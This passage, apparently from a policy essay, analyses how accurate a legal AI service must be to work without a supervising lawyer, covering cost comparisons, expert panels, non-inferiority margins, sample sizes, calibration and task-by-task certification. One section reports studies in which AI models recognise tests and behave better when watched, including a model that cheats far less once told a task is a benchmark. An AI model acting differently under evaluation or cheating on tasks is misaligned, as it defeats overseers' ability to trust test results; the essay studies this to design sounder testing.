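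Users would lose less from wrong advice if they could recognize it. If tenants spotted and ignored half the wrong answers, the average loss from a wrong answer would halve, and with B = 2A the threshold would fall from 67 to 50 percent. But most users don't seem to check. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, only 17.3 percent of posts reported independent verification, while 13.1 percent documented wrong or invented law. Errors were probably more common than that, since people can't report the ones they never noticed. A system's own confidence may not help users much in spotting errors either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian contract law and found a high-confidence error rate of up to 31.7 percent where a recent amendment had changed the rules.

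The same mistake may also harm a tenant more when it comes from software. A client can sue a careless lawyer for malpractice. Bonardi and Branting accept that malpractice law would not apply to the AI systems they want to exempt from rules against the unauthorized practice of law, at least in the jurisdictions they know. They also doubt that most people without lawyers could afford to sue the provider on other grounds.

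Mistakes also create work for courts and opponents. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, a number that was growing each year. Opponents or court staff had to look for those cases. If each user imposes an average burden of E on other people, the threshold becomes (B + E) / (A + B). With B = 2A and E = 0.2A, it rises from 67 to 73 percent. The number of users also matters again, because a court that can absorb 50 flawed filings a month may fall badly behind with 500. The regulator should count only wasted effort in E. A landlord who loses an eviction case because the notice was invalid has suffered no harm that the rule should prevent.

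Escher and colleagues have a more basic objection to exempting systems that score above a threshold. They argue that legal expertise lies partly in the relationship with a client, which a score doesn't capture. The attorneys in their study complained that chatbots directed users instead of explaining their options, and one found an answer "[w]orrying in its certainty". A chatbot could give flawless instructions for fighting an eviction to a tenant who would rather move out with a month's notice and a good reference. The researchers' objection is a good reason to impose duties such as confidentiality alongside a threshold, but a threshold is still needed because a system that respected its users' choices could give them the wrong deadline.

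Bonardi and Branting respond to such worries that withholding help also harms people. People without lawyers already lose their homes, their wages and custody of their children, and accurate guidance could prevent some of those losses. Bonardi and Branting therefore reject a demand for 100 percent accuracy, noting that no one needs a perfect bar exam score to become a lawyer. Extra testing also takes time. According to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *When Courts Meet GenAI* (2026), Alaska's court system expected to spend three months on an AI tool but took more than a year because the tool's guidance had to be highly accurate. The court still added a warning because no system can guarantee a perfect answer every time.

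This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants to wait for a flawless system. But it doesn't show how accurate a system should be, because the harm of withholding it depends on what other legal help people can get. It also leaves out a third option between withholding the system and letting it work alone, which is to have a lawyer check its work.

### Working alone compared with being checked

Suppose the service makes a serious error in a share e of cases, and each error costs L. A lawyer's review costs r per case and catches and corrects a share c of the errors. Without review, the expected loss per case is eL. With review, it is r + (1 − c)eL, the price of the review plus the cost of the errors the lawyer misses. Review pays when

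r < ceL, or e > r / (cL)

Lonkar derives a more general form of this condition for financial documents, using whatever error rate remains after review.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $200 and catches 80 percent of errors, and that an error costs $20,000. The limit on the error rate is then 200 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 1.25 percent. A service with a 3 percent error rate should keep its lawyer, because each $200 review prevents an average of $480 in losses. At a 0.5 percent error rate, the review would prevent an average of only $80 in losses, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

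If an error costs $500, the limit becomes 200 / (0.8 × 500), or 50 percent. On cost alone, a system that got almost half its cases wrong should work without a lawyer, because review would cost more than it saved. If an error costs less than $250, review wouldn't pay for itself even if the system was wrong every time.

Nobody should license such a system. The calculation shows only whether the system is cheaper with a supervising lawyer or without one, and both may be worse than having no system. If correct advice is worth $250 and wrong advice costs $500, the accuracy rule requires the system to be right at least two-thirds of the time, so a system that is right half the time fails either way. A regulator has to apply both the calculation and the accuracy rule.

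Relying on cost alone also gives the least protection to people with small claims, many of whom are poor. A $500 loss may mean an unpaid electric bill for one person and very little for another, but the formula treats both losses the same. In addition, the provider pays for the review while the tenant suffers the error, so a provider that faces no liability will save money by dropping review at any error rate.

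The share of errors that reviewers catch is a weak point in the calculation. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined New York's rules and guidance on AI in the courts and found that they rely on human review, although nobody has measured how well it catches errors in legal AI output. Williams also explains that one figure can't cover all errors, because a reviewer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up but has to repeat the research to find out that a draft omits a controlling case.

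If each omission costs $20,000, a quick $200 review that catches only 20 percent of omissions saves more than it costs when omissions occur in more than 5 percent of cases. Repeating the research might cost $1,000 and catch 90 percent, which would make it worthwhile above about 5.6 percent. The case for unsupervised work is stronger when review is less effective or more expensive. But a low catch rate may be a reason to improve the review rather than abandon it, for example by having the lawyer speak to the tenant as well as read the draft.

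Software could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted citation errors into excerpts from legal briefs, producing a set of 1,300, and GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors when it could search for evidence in several steps. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0 percent. If both figures come from the same pooled results, only about two in five of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would still have to separate the correct warnings from the false ones.

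Reviewers can also spoil good answers, as some students did in the trial with debt cases. In the $20,000 example, if the lawyer spoils 1 percent of the good answers, the limit rises from 1.25 to about 2.5 percent. The effect is large because most answers are good, so the lawyer has many chances to spoil one.

How carefully people check depends on how often they expect to find a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to look. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is no longer worth the time when the error rate falls below about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and aims to minimize total time will always let through about 0.85 percent of the work with an error. With a better AI system, that reviewer spends less time checking,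 so the work gets faster but no more accurate.

If this is roughly right, clients may see little benefit from better AI systems, apart from lower bills, as long as lawyers review the work. The result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search for errors, and on reviewers knowing the error rate. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but this is a reason not to tell supervising attorneys that a system is "99 percent accurate" unless somebody has measured it on their kind of case.

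An attorney can also review some of an AI's actions rather than all or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an AI agent that takes many actions. If an error in one action doesn't affect the others, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise to review none. If unreviewed errors carry into later actions, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In one example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed. In the eviction service, a wrong rent figure from the interview would carry into the answer form and then the filing instructions, so a short check of the facts after the interview might prevent more harm than a longer check of the finished form.

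### Asking a panel of experts

Licensing bodies have set pass marks for people for decades without quantifying the harm that mistakes cause. In the Angoff method, a common approach, experts imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is the pass mark.

Suppose three housing lawyers set a pass mark for three items in the eviction test. For each item, every lawyer estimates the percentage of barely competent housing lawyers who would get it right.

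| Item | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline of ten court days | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Recognizes that the notice overstates the rent | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| Warns that the landlord can serve a corrected notice | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The averages add up to 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2.25 correct items out of three, or 75 percent. In the modified version of the method, panelists discuss and then revise their estimates. If Lawyer 3 had started at 60 percent for the deadline, the first-round pass mark would have been 72 percent. The others might have replied that a lawyer who doesn't know the deadline isn't competent to defend an eviction.

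The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) used this method for its NextGen bar exam, which launched in July 2026. Bob Schwartz (2025), who directs its work on test measurement, describes the three-day workshop that produced the recommended pass mark. The 84 panelists came from 40 jurisdictions, and more than 80 percent worked with new lawyers or had done so recently. They used the Angoff method for multiple-choice questions. For written work, they read real candidates' answers without seeing the scores and, for each question, chose two answers they considered just good enough. If graders had given those two answers a 3 and a 4, the pass mark for the question fell between them.

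On the last day, the panelists used the Hofstee method, in which they state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. This guards against the panel being too strict or too lenient without realizing it. A panel for an AI system could similarly state the largest share of tenants who may receive unsafe advice, then check whether a system at the proposed pass mark would stay within that limit.

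An expert panel can draw on knowledge that no formula contains, but part of the bar exam's method doesn't suit a decision to remove supervision. Strong answers can make up for weak ones in the total score, so the panel would have to set a separate limit for fatal errors.

Schwartz reports that the panelists imagined a candidate with basic knowledge and skills who might still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment. That is a sensible minimum for a new lawyer who can ask a colleague, but a panel deciding whether software may work alone should picture a lawyer who can handle the particular task with nobody to ask. That panel's estimates would probably be higher.

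Even a careful panel doesn't produce a single correct number. NCBE's *NextGen Guidance Brief Recommended Passing Score Range* (2025) combined the workshop's results with other evidence, including a comparison with scores on the old exam and an analysis of pass rates. It recommended a range of 610 to 620, on a scale from 500 to 750, and left the choice to each jurisdiction. Iowa and Washington chose 610, while Illinois and Pennsylvania chose 620 (NCBE, *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*).

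### Requiring AI to be no worse than lawyers

The remaining approach measures real lawyers instead of imagining a candidate. The regulator allows the system to work alone if its rate of unsafe answers exceeds the lawyers' rate by no more than a stated margin. Medical researchers use the same idea, called non-inferiority, to decide whether a cheaper or simpler treatment can replace an established one. Williams finds calls in New York's official record for a related comparison, between an AI tool and the way people do the task now.

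If housing lawyers give unsafe answers in 3 percent of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the system passes at 4 percent or below. Some margin is necessary because no test of reasonable size can show that two rates are exactly equal. A slightly worse service may also be worth having if it is cheaper.

The regulator should justify the size of the margin. If an unsafe answer costs $20,000, one extra percentage point of unsafe answers costs each tenant $200 on average, so a one-point margin is justified only if working without a lawyer saves each tenant at least that much. For a service with 10,000 users, that margin also allows up to 100 more unsafe answers. It would be far too large for an error that lawyers make only once in 1,000 cases, because the system could make that error 11 times as often. The regulator should therefore set separate margins for the worst errors.

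Later systems should also be tested against the lawyers' error rate. If each new version only has to come within one percentage point of the version it replaces, the error rate could rise from 3 to 8 percent over five successive versions without any of them failing the test.

This standard is easy to explain to the public and doesn't require anyone to estimate the value of a home. But it depends on which lawyers take the test, and a system can pass while making the same mistakes they do. The standard can also be too strict where people have no access to a lawyer, and too lenient for a system that repeats one mistake for thousands of users.

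### When the methods disagree

The table applies the four methods to two tasks. All the figures are invented. Each limit is the highest rate of seriously wrong answers that the method would permit. For the eviction answer, correct advice is worth $5,000 and an error costs $20,000. For a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, correct advice is worth $250 and an error costs $500. As before, review costs $200 and catches 80 percent of errors.

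| Method | Eviction answer | Deposit letter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | 20% | 33% |
| Comparison with review | 1.25% | 50% |
| Expert panel | 5% | 10% |
| Lawyers' error rate plus a margin | 3% + 1 point = 4% | 11% + 2 points = 13% |

An eviction service with a 3 percent error rate would meet the threshold set by every method except the comparison with attorney review. It would help tenants who have nothing else, meet the panel's standard and come close to lawyers' performance, but a $200 check would still prevent more harm than it cost. An attorney should therefore keep reviewing the service's work if a legal aid office can provide that check. The 1.25 percent limit comes from comparing the service with attorney review, which isn't an option for the tenant when no lawyer is available.

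That would mean accepting a lower standard for people in places with fewer lawyers, which is uncomfortable. The alternative is to deny them a service that would probably help, on the grounds that a better one exists elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the service there only if it also meets the lawyers' standard and the separate limits on ruinous errors, since the accuracy rule alone would permit an unsafe answer for one tenant in five.

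For the deposit letter, comparing costs gives the most lenient limit and the panel gives the strictest. A system that is wrong in 12 percent of cases would fail the panel's standard but pass the lawyers'. The panel's standard is stricter when panelists expect more of lawyers than lawyers deliver, perhaps because the panelists are specialists. They could look at the lawyers' actual results before settling their estimates, as the bar exam's panel did with real candidates' answers. If they still preferred 10 percent, they would be judging lawyers' current work inadequate, and the regulator should ask why software must meet a standard that licensed lawyers don't.

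### Who should choose

The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* describes how high to set a pass mark as a basic policy question. Experts can estimate how often a late filing makes a tenant lose the case, but they have no special authority to decide how many such losses are acceptable in exchange for cheaper legal help.

Everyone with relevant expertise also has a stake in where the threshold is set. Vendors benefit from a low threshold, while lawyers may benefit from a high one because rules against the unauthorized practice of law limit competition. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers file complaints under those rules more often than consumers do. The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* (2023) advises that people who set a standard should be respected experts without conflicts of interest. Such experts are hard to find when the question is whether lawyers are necessary,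 so a panel of only practicing lawyers would be a mistake.

Bonardi and Branting would let whichever body regulates legal practice make the decision or appoint an outside organization with technical expertise to make it. Williams argues that legal aid offices and trial judges shouldn't have to test AI tools themselves, although New York's guidance often leaves them to do so. Ideally, independent testers would measure the error rates, and housing lawyers and court staff would explain what each error does to a case. Tenants should have a say in how much weight each loss carries, since they know what it is like to lose a home or go without $500. A court or regulator that answers to the public would then choose the threshold and publish its reasons.

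The regulator should choose the threshold before it sees any system's results. Lonkar recommends fixing the limits in advance and refusing to relax them if no system qualifies, since otherwise the best available system tends to become the standard. The regulator can still plan changes, as Oregon's Supreme Court did when it set the pass mark at 615 for the July 2026 bar exam and 620 for later exams.

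## How much testing shows that the threshold is met

Once a regulator has chosen a limit, it has to decide how much evidence to demand. Suppose the limit for the eviction service is 1.25 percent unsafe answers, the figure from the comparison with attorney review, and the service gives two unsafe answers in a test of 200 cases. Its score of 1 percent is within the limit, but a service that actually gives unsafe answers 2 percent of the time would do at least that well in nearly one test out of four.

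A test only estimates the true rate, which is the share of answers that would be unsafe if the service handled an endless supply of similar cases. The regulator should therefore compare the threshold with the 95 percent upper limit, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with the test result. For two unsafe answers in 200 cases, the upper limit is about 3.1 percent. That is above the threshold, so this service hasn't shown that it meets it.

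### The rule of three

The calculation is easiest when a test finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

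p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many cases without an error are needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an error rate is below a limit. They divide 3 by the limit. To show that its error rate is below 1.25 percent, the service needs about 3 / 0.0125 = 240 cases without an error. To show that no more than one tenant in 1,000 receives a late filing date, it needs about 3,000 cases without a late date. A regulator who wanted 99 percent confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6.

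The eviction test plan falls short of both figures. Passing all 200 ordinary cases would give an upper limit of 1.5 percent on the failure rate, and passing all 60 deadline cases would give 5 percent. Combining all 540 cases wouldn't help, because the plan deliberately includes a far larger share of rare cases than tenants would bring. At four attorney-hours each, 3,000 cases would take 12,000 hours, or between five and six years of one lawyer's time. Having an ordinary program count the court days would take less attorney time, since a lawyer can check its fixed rules directly. The test would then only have to show that the service gives the program the right starting date, though that also takes many cases.

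Good services often fail a test that allows no errors. A service with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, well inside the limit, has only a 30 percent chance of getting through 240 cases without an error. A longer test can allow a few errors and still support the same conclusion.

| Errors allowed | Upper limit | Cases needed for a 1.25% limit | Chance that a service with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
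|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 240 | 30% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 380 | 43% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 505 | 54% |
| 6 | 11.8 / n | 950 | 80% |

The regulator has to choose a row before the test starts, because a developer who is allowed to keep adding cases will eventually reach a point where the results look good enough to stop.

Rejecting a system takes much less evidence than approving it, so a small test can be enough to reject one even though it can't justify letting one work without a supervising attorney. If the service makes three serious errors in its first 20 cases, its true rate of serious errors is almost certainly above 4 percent, and testing can stop without running the other 220 cases.

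### What present benchmarks can show

For a score that isn't close to zero or 100 percent, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, where s is the score and n the number of tasks:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.08 percent on LAB's 120 held-out tasks, with a standard error of √(0.2708 × 0.7292 / 120), or about four percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 19 to 35 percent. Where Vals AI's LAB page has error bars, they show one standard error, so they are only about half as wide as that interval. Muse Ember, second with 25.00 percent, is two and a half tasks behind Gemini 4 Argon, and even Qwen 4 Max, seventh with 21.25 percent, may be just as good as Gemini.

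This formula fails when a system makes no errors on the test, which is the case that matters most for unsupervised work. Then s(1 − s) = 0, so the standard error is zero and the result looks certain, whether the test had five cases or 5,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which work well with few cases and with scores near 0 or 100 percent.

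They also argue that each sub-task needs its own analysis, since questions from different sub-tasks aren't samples of the same thing. That is awkward for anyone who wants to grant permission by field of law. LAB has only about five held-out tasks per practice area. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A system that did all five tasks perfectly could still have an error rate of up to 45 percent in that field. A system that correctly answered all 11 immigration questions on Legal Research Bench could still have an error rate of up to 24 percent.

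Testing more models doesn't make up for having few tasks. Vals AI reports that the 44 models it tested fully passed an average of 30.5 percent of tasks in energy and natural resources, the highest figure for any field. All 44 attempted the same few tasks, so the average may be high because the models are better at energy law or because Harvey wrote some easy energy tasks.

Showing an error rate below 1.25 percent in all 24 fields would take at least 5,760 error-free cases. Testing more fields also makes a system more likely to pass at least one by chance. If its true error rate were exactly at the limit in every field, it would have a 5 percent chance of passing in each and a 71 percent chance of passing in at least one. The developer could then advertise that field. A regulator should therefore ask the developer to name the field beforehand and should grant permission only there. Good results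 in contract law are a reason to test a system on evictions, but they can't replace testing it on eviction cases.

### Testing against lawyers and a margin

When the standard is "no worse than lawyers", both error rates are uncertain. Suppose the service gives six unsafe answers in 200 cases, and a group of housing lawyers also gives six in 200. The observed difference is zero, but the 95 percent upper limit on the true difference is about 2.8 percentage points. If the regulator allows a margin of one point, the service hasn't passed.

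A badly designed test would pass the service anyway, by checking only whether it was significantly worse than the lawyers. If the service gave ten unsafe answers and the lawyers gave six, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant in a test this small, even though the service could be more than five percentage points worse. Under that rule, a smaller test is easier to pass. A proper non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the service, which passes only if the upper limit on the difference is below the margin.

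The number of cases each side must answer is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (m − (a − b))²

Here a is the service's true error rate, b is the lawyers', and m is the margin. The value 1.645 allows at most a 5 percent chance of passing a service that is worse than the lawyers by the full margin, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of passing a service whose error rate is a. The table assumes lawyers give unsafe answers in 3 percent of cases.

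| Margin | Cases per side if the service's true rate is 3% | Cases per side if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 14,400 | 1,340 |
| 1 point | 3,600 | 750 |
| 2 points | 900 | 335 |

When the service and the lawyers are equally good, halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the margin. Miller derives the same relationship for comparing two models, with an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. Developers therefore have a reason to argue for a wide margin, but regulators should resist it because the margin is supposed to reflect how much extra harm is acceptable. As the right-hand column shows, a service that is clearly better than lawyers needs only about a fifth as many cases at a one-point margin.

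Having both sides answer the same cases also reduces the number needed, provided they tend to find the same ones difficult. If their failures had a correlation of 0.3, the number would fall from 3,600 to about 2,500, which is still a lot of work for the lawyers. For an error that lawyers make once in 1,000 cases, a test that allowed the service one more error per 1,000 would require more than 12,000 cases per side. A fixed limit is more practical for such errors because only the service has to take the test.

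### When the cases aren't independent

All these formulas assume that each case is drawn independently from the cases the service will handle. Test designers often break this assumption to save money, for instance by writing ten variations on one tenant's file. The eviction plan breaks it by taking its files from five counties. Each county's courts and landlords have their own practices, so files from the same county are not independent.

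*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (cases per group − 1)

The symbol ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 240 files come equally from the five counties, 48 from each, and ρ is only 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 47, or 1.94, so the 240 files provide about as much information as 124 independent ones. If the test finds no errors, it supports an upper limit of 2.4 percent on the error rate, nearly twice the limit the regulator set. Drawing a few files from each of many counties would avoid most of this loss of information at little extra cost.

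The effect can be much larger. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, which is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the questions. Yang and colleagues likewise collected 1,539 rubric scores, but on only 30 tasks. Adding more attorneys would make the scores on those tasks more reliable, but it wouldn't show how the results would carry over to other legal work. Repeated runs of one case are useful for measuring how much the system's answers vary, but they don't show how it would perform on other cases either.

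The formulas still hold when the service repeats a mistake for every similar tenant, as long as the testers draw tenants at random from everyone the service will help. The affected tenants will then appear in the test in roughly their true proportion. The formulas become unreliable if that proportion later changes, for instance in a month with a court holiday that the test period didn't have.

### After the test

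Tenants who use the service may differ from the people in the test files, who sought help at legal aid offices and self-help centers. An online service might attract tenants who write at midnight from a phone. Suppose one user in ten brings a kind of problem that the test left out, and the service gives unsafe answers to a tenth of them. Those errors alone would affect 1 percent of all users, which is most of the 1.25 percent allowance, and testing more files from the same sources would not reveal them.

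The service also changes. Newer models are often better, but *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

Changes to the software around a model can also affect test results. For the current version of LAB, Vals AI changed how the software handles long documents and what it does when a model stops before finishing, then reran every model from scratch. An eviction service likewise consists of a model, instructions, search tools and forms, and replacing any of them can make an earlier test result invalid.

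If the developer updates the service every month, proving the 1.25 percent limit each time would take 2,880 clean cases a year. It is more realistic to freeze the approved version and retest when the developer has a substantial improvement. When only the law changes, lawyers can write new cases for the affected rule. Old test cases are still useful after an update because a new failure on one of them is a clear warning, but passing them again proves little, since the developer may have tuned the service on them.

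Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A service exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a clean-run test, but a developer who takes ten separate tests has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one. Testing ten slightly different versions and submitting the best has the same effect. The regulator should require developers to register every attempt and make the test stricter as attempts accumulate. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass below 5 percent across ten attempts, each would need about 424 clean cases instead of 240.

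### Models that suspect a test

Sampling also relies on the system behaving the same way in the test as in use. People behave better when an examiner is watching, and there is growing evidence that some AI models do too. Anthropic had investigators examine its models' internal activity during simulated tasks designed to reveal bad behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post reasonably criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

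In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured such a change directly. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt opened by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, 57 percent against 53. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single artificial task. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness also rose in Chinese models, from near zero to close to US levels within a few months.

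None of these results concerns legal advice, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested probably affects some parts of a legal test more than others. Suspicion can't teach a model California's notice rule, but it can lead the model to take more care, or to admit that a search failed when it would otherwise have claimed success. The parts of the eviction test that cover professional duties and broken tools are therefore the most likely to be affected. If suspicion reduced false claims about searches as much as it reduced Fable 5.2's cheating, a test that supported a limit of 1.25 percent would be consistent with a rate of about 6 percent in actual use.

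Testers can make the test harder to recognize by sending tenants' real messages, with their permission, through the interface that tenants use. They can also run the same cases with and without a line announcing a test. If the error rates differ, the higher one should count. Checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is less dependable than it was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

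### Answering only when confidence is high

A service that can't meet the limit across all cases might meet it on the cases where it is most confident, and pass the rest to a lawyer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence cut-off can lower the risk but always leaves more people waiting for a lawyer.

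The cut-off should come from test results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for choosing it. Testers try different cut-offs on cases with known answers and, for each cut-off, calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the answers the system would release. They then choose the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit is acceptable.

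The rule of three still applies, but only to the released answers. If the eviction service answers 60 percent of cases, it takes about 400 test cases to get 240 released answers. Trying many cut-offs is another form of repeated testing, so the final cut-off needs checking on fresh cases.

All this depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. When a well-calibrated system reports 90 percent confidence, it is right about 90 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. Choosing a more accurate model doesn't solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated.

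The evidence from law is similar. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, the study of Indian contract law, had three consumer systems rate their confidence out of ten. Meta AI gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least nine on almost a third of the 60 problems, Perplexity on 15.0 percent and ChatGPT on 6.7 percent. On the ten problems about recently changed law, their accuracy fell to between 50 and 70 percent. The prompt required the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence. Even so, a cut-off at nine would have released many of the wrong answers.

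Demir tested whether models can tell when the right answer is missing from a list of choices. Each of 5,314 questions quoted a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to pick the description of what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so the right response was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 percent of those questions.

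Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, made the same mistake 30 percent of the time, but it also rejected 26 percent of the questions that did have a correct choice.

Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of questions, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Stricter policies cut wrong citations to about 2 percent or less, but most of these policies sent more than half the questions to a person. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates could be lower in ordinary research. Still, the results suggest that keeping the error rate very low may leave the system with less than half the work.

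A study of court outcomes supports the same conclusion. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test a system that predicts whether the court found a violation. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company. The tuned system decided some cases alone, with 96.8 percent accuracy, and sent the rest to people. Its errors in the cases it decided alone amounted to 0.5 percent of all cases. These figures imply that it decided only about one case in six alone. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted a violation would have been right in 89.8 percent of the cases.

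One of Saka's failed methods of combining evidence assumed that about 90 percent of cases were violations. It was then applied to a sample in which only half were, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 16 to 46 percentage points. An eviction service could make the same mistake if it set its cut-off using tenants with strong defenses and then attracted many without them.

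The service may also be justifiably confident about the case as described and still give the wrong advice because it is missing a fact, such as the rent increase. The test of the cut-off therefore has to start with the tenant's first message, as the main test does, so that these mistakes count against the cut-off.

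## Granting autonomy by task and in stages

A law license covers every field of law from the day a lawyer receives it. Software needs narrower permission, because a system that drafts sound answers to eviction lawsuits may still mishandle a request to set aside a default judgment. Test results apply only to the tasks in the test, so a regulator should grant permission for one named task at a time.

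The regulator can also reduce supervision in stages. Writing the 3,000 test cases needed to support the limit on late filing dates would take attorneys years. If the eviction service opens with an attorney checking every answer, 300 tenants a month would provide 3,000 real cases in ten months, and the attorney can correct mistakes before they reach tenants. But attorneys miss some errors, so a low number of corrections can make the service look safer than it is. A second attorney should check some of the same answers without seeing the first attorney's corrections.

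### Certifying one capability at a time

Bonardi and Branting set out a procedure for granting autonomy by task. They call a system that performs one legal task a capability, such as a document program set up to draft a tenant's answer. The body that regulates legal practice, or an outside certifier it appoints, first lists the tasks it will regulate. For each task, it picks a benchmark, a performance measure and a minimum score, which the accuracy rule can help set. It also approves a query classifier, a program that identifies which task a user's message calls for.

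The provider then has to show that the system reaches the minimum on every task it wants to offer. A certified system would be exempt from UPL rules, but only for the tasks on its certificate. The eviction service might be certified to give general information and draft answers but not to predict outcomes. If a tenant asked "Will I win?", the service would say that it isn't certified to answer that question. The provider could add prediction later by passing the test for that task.

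The choice of benchmark is a weak point. Bonardi and Branting suggest that when a task has no benchmark, developers could start by proposing the dataset they used to build the capability. A system is likely to do well on examples used to build it, so the certifier should use such data only as a model for writing new cases.

### When the classifier is wrong

A service can exceed the limit on unsafe answers even if its certified capabilities stay within it. Suppose 1,000 people write to the eviction service in a month, 700 with problems it is certified to handle and 300 with other problems. The certified capabilities give unsafe answers to 1 percent of the 700, or seven people, which is within the 1.25 percent limit. The classifier mistakenly accepts 5 percent of the other problems, or 15, and the service gives unsafe answers to six of them. In total, the service gives unsafe answers to 13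 of 715 people, or 1.8 percent, which exceeds the limit.

Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid because Bonardi and Branting's classifier gives each message a single label. A tenant who asks how long they have to move out seems to want general information, but a good reply depends on whether the landlord's notice is valid, which requires assessing the facts of the case.

The label for non-legal messages carries a different risk. The proposal lets a system respond to messages that need no legal capability, so no certificate covers those replies. A tenant might ask, "Can I visit my sister next week?" If the deadline for filing an answer falls that week, a yes could lose the tenant the case. The classifier also has to recheck the whole conversation after each message, since the tenant may not mention a rent subsidy until the fourth message.

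The test plan for the eviction service includes 30 cases just outside its limits. Correctly declining all 30 would show only that the service wrongly accepts fewer than about 10 percent of such cases. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 cases, all correctly declined. These would be fairly quick to mark, because the judge only has to check whether the service took the case and, if not, whether it told the tenant about the deadline and where to get help.

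### Watching for drift

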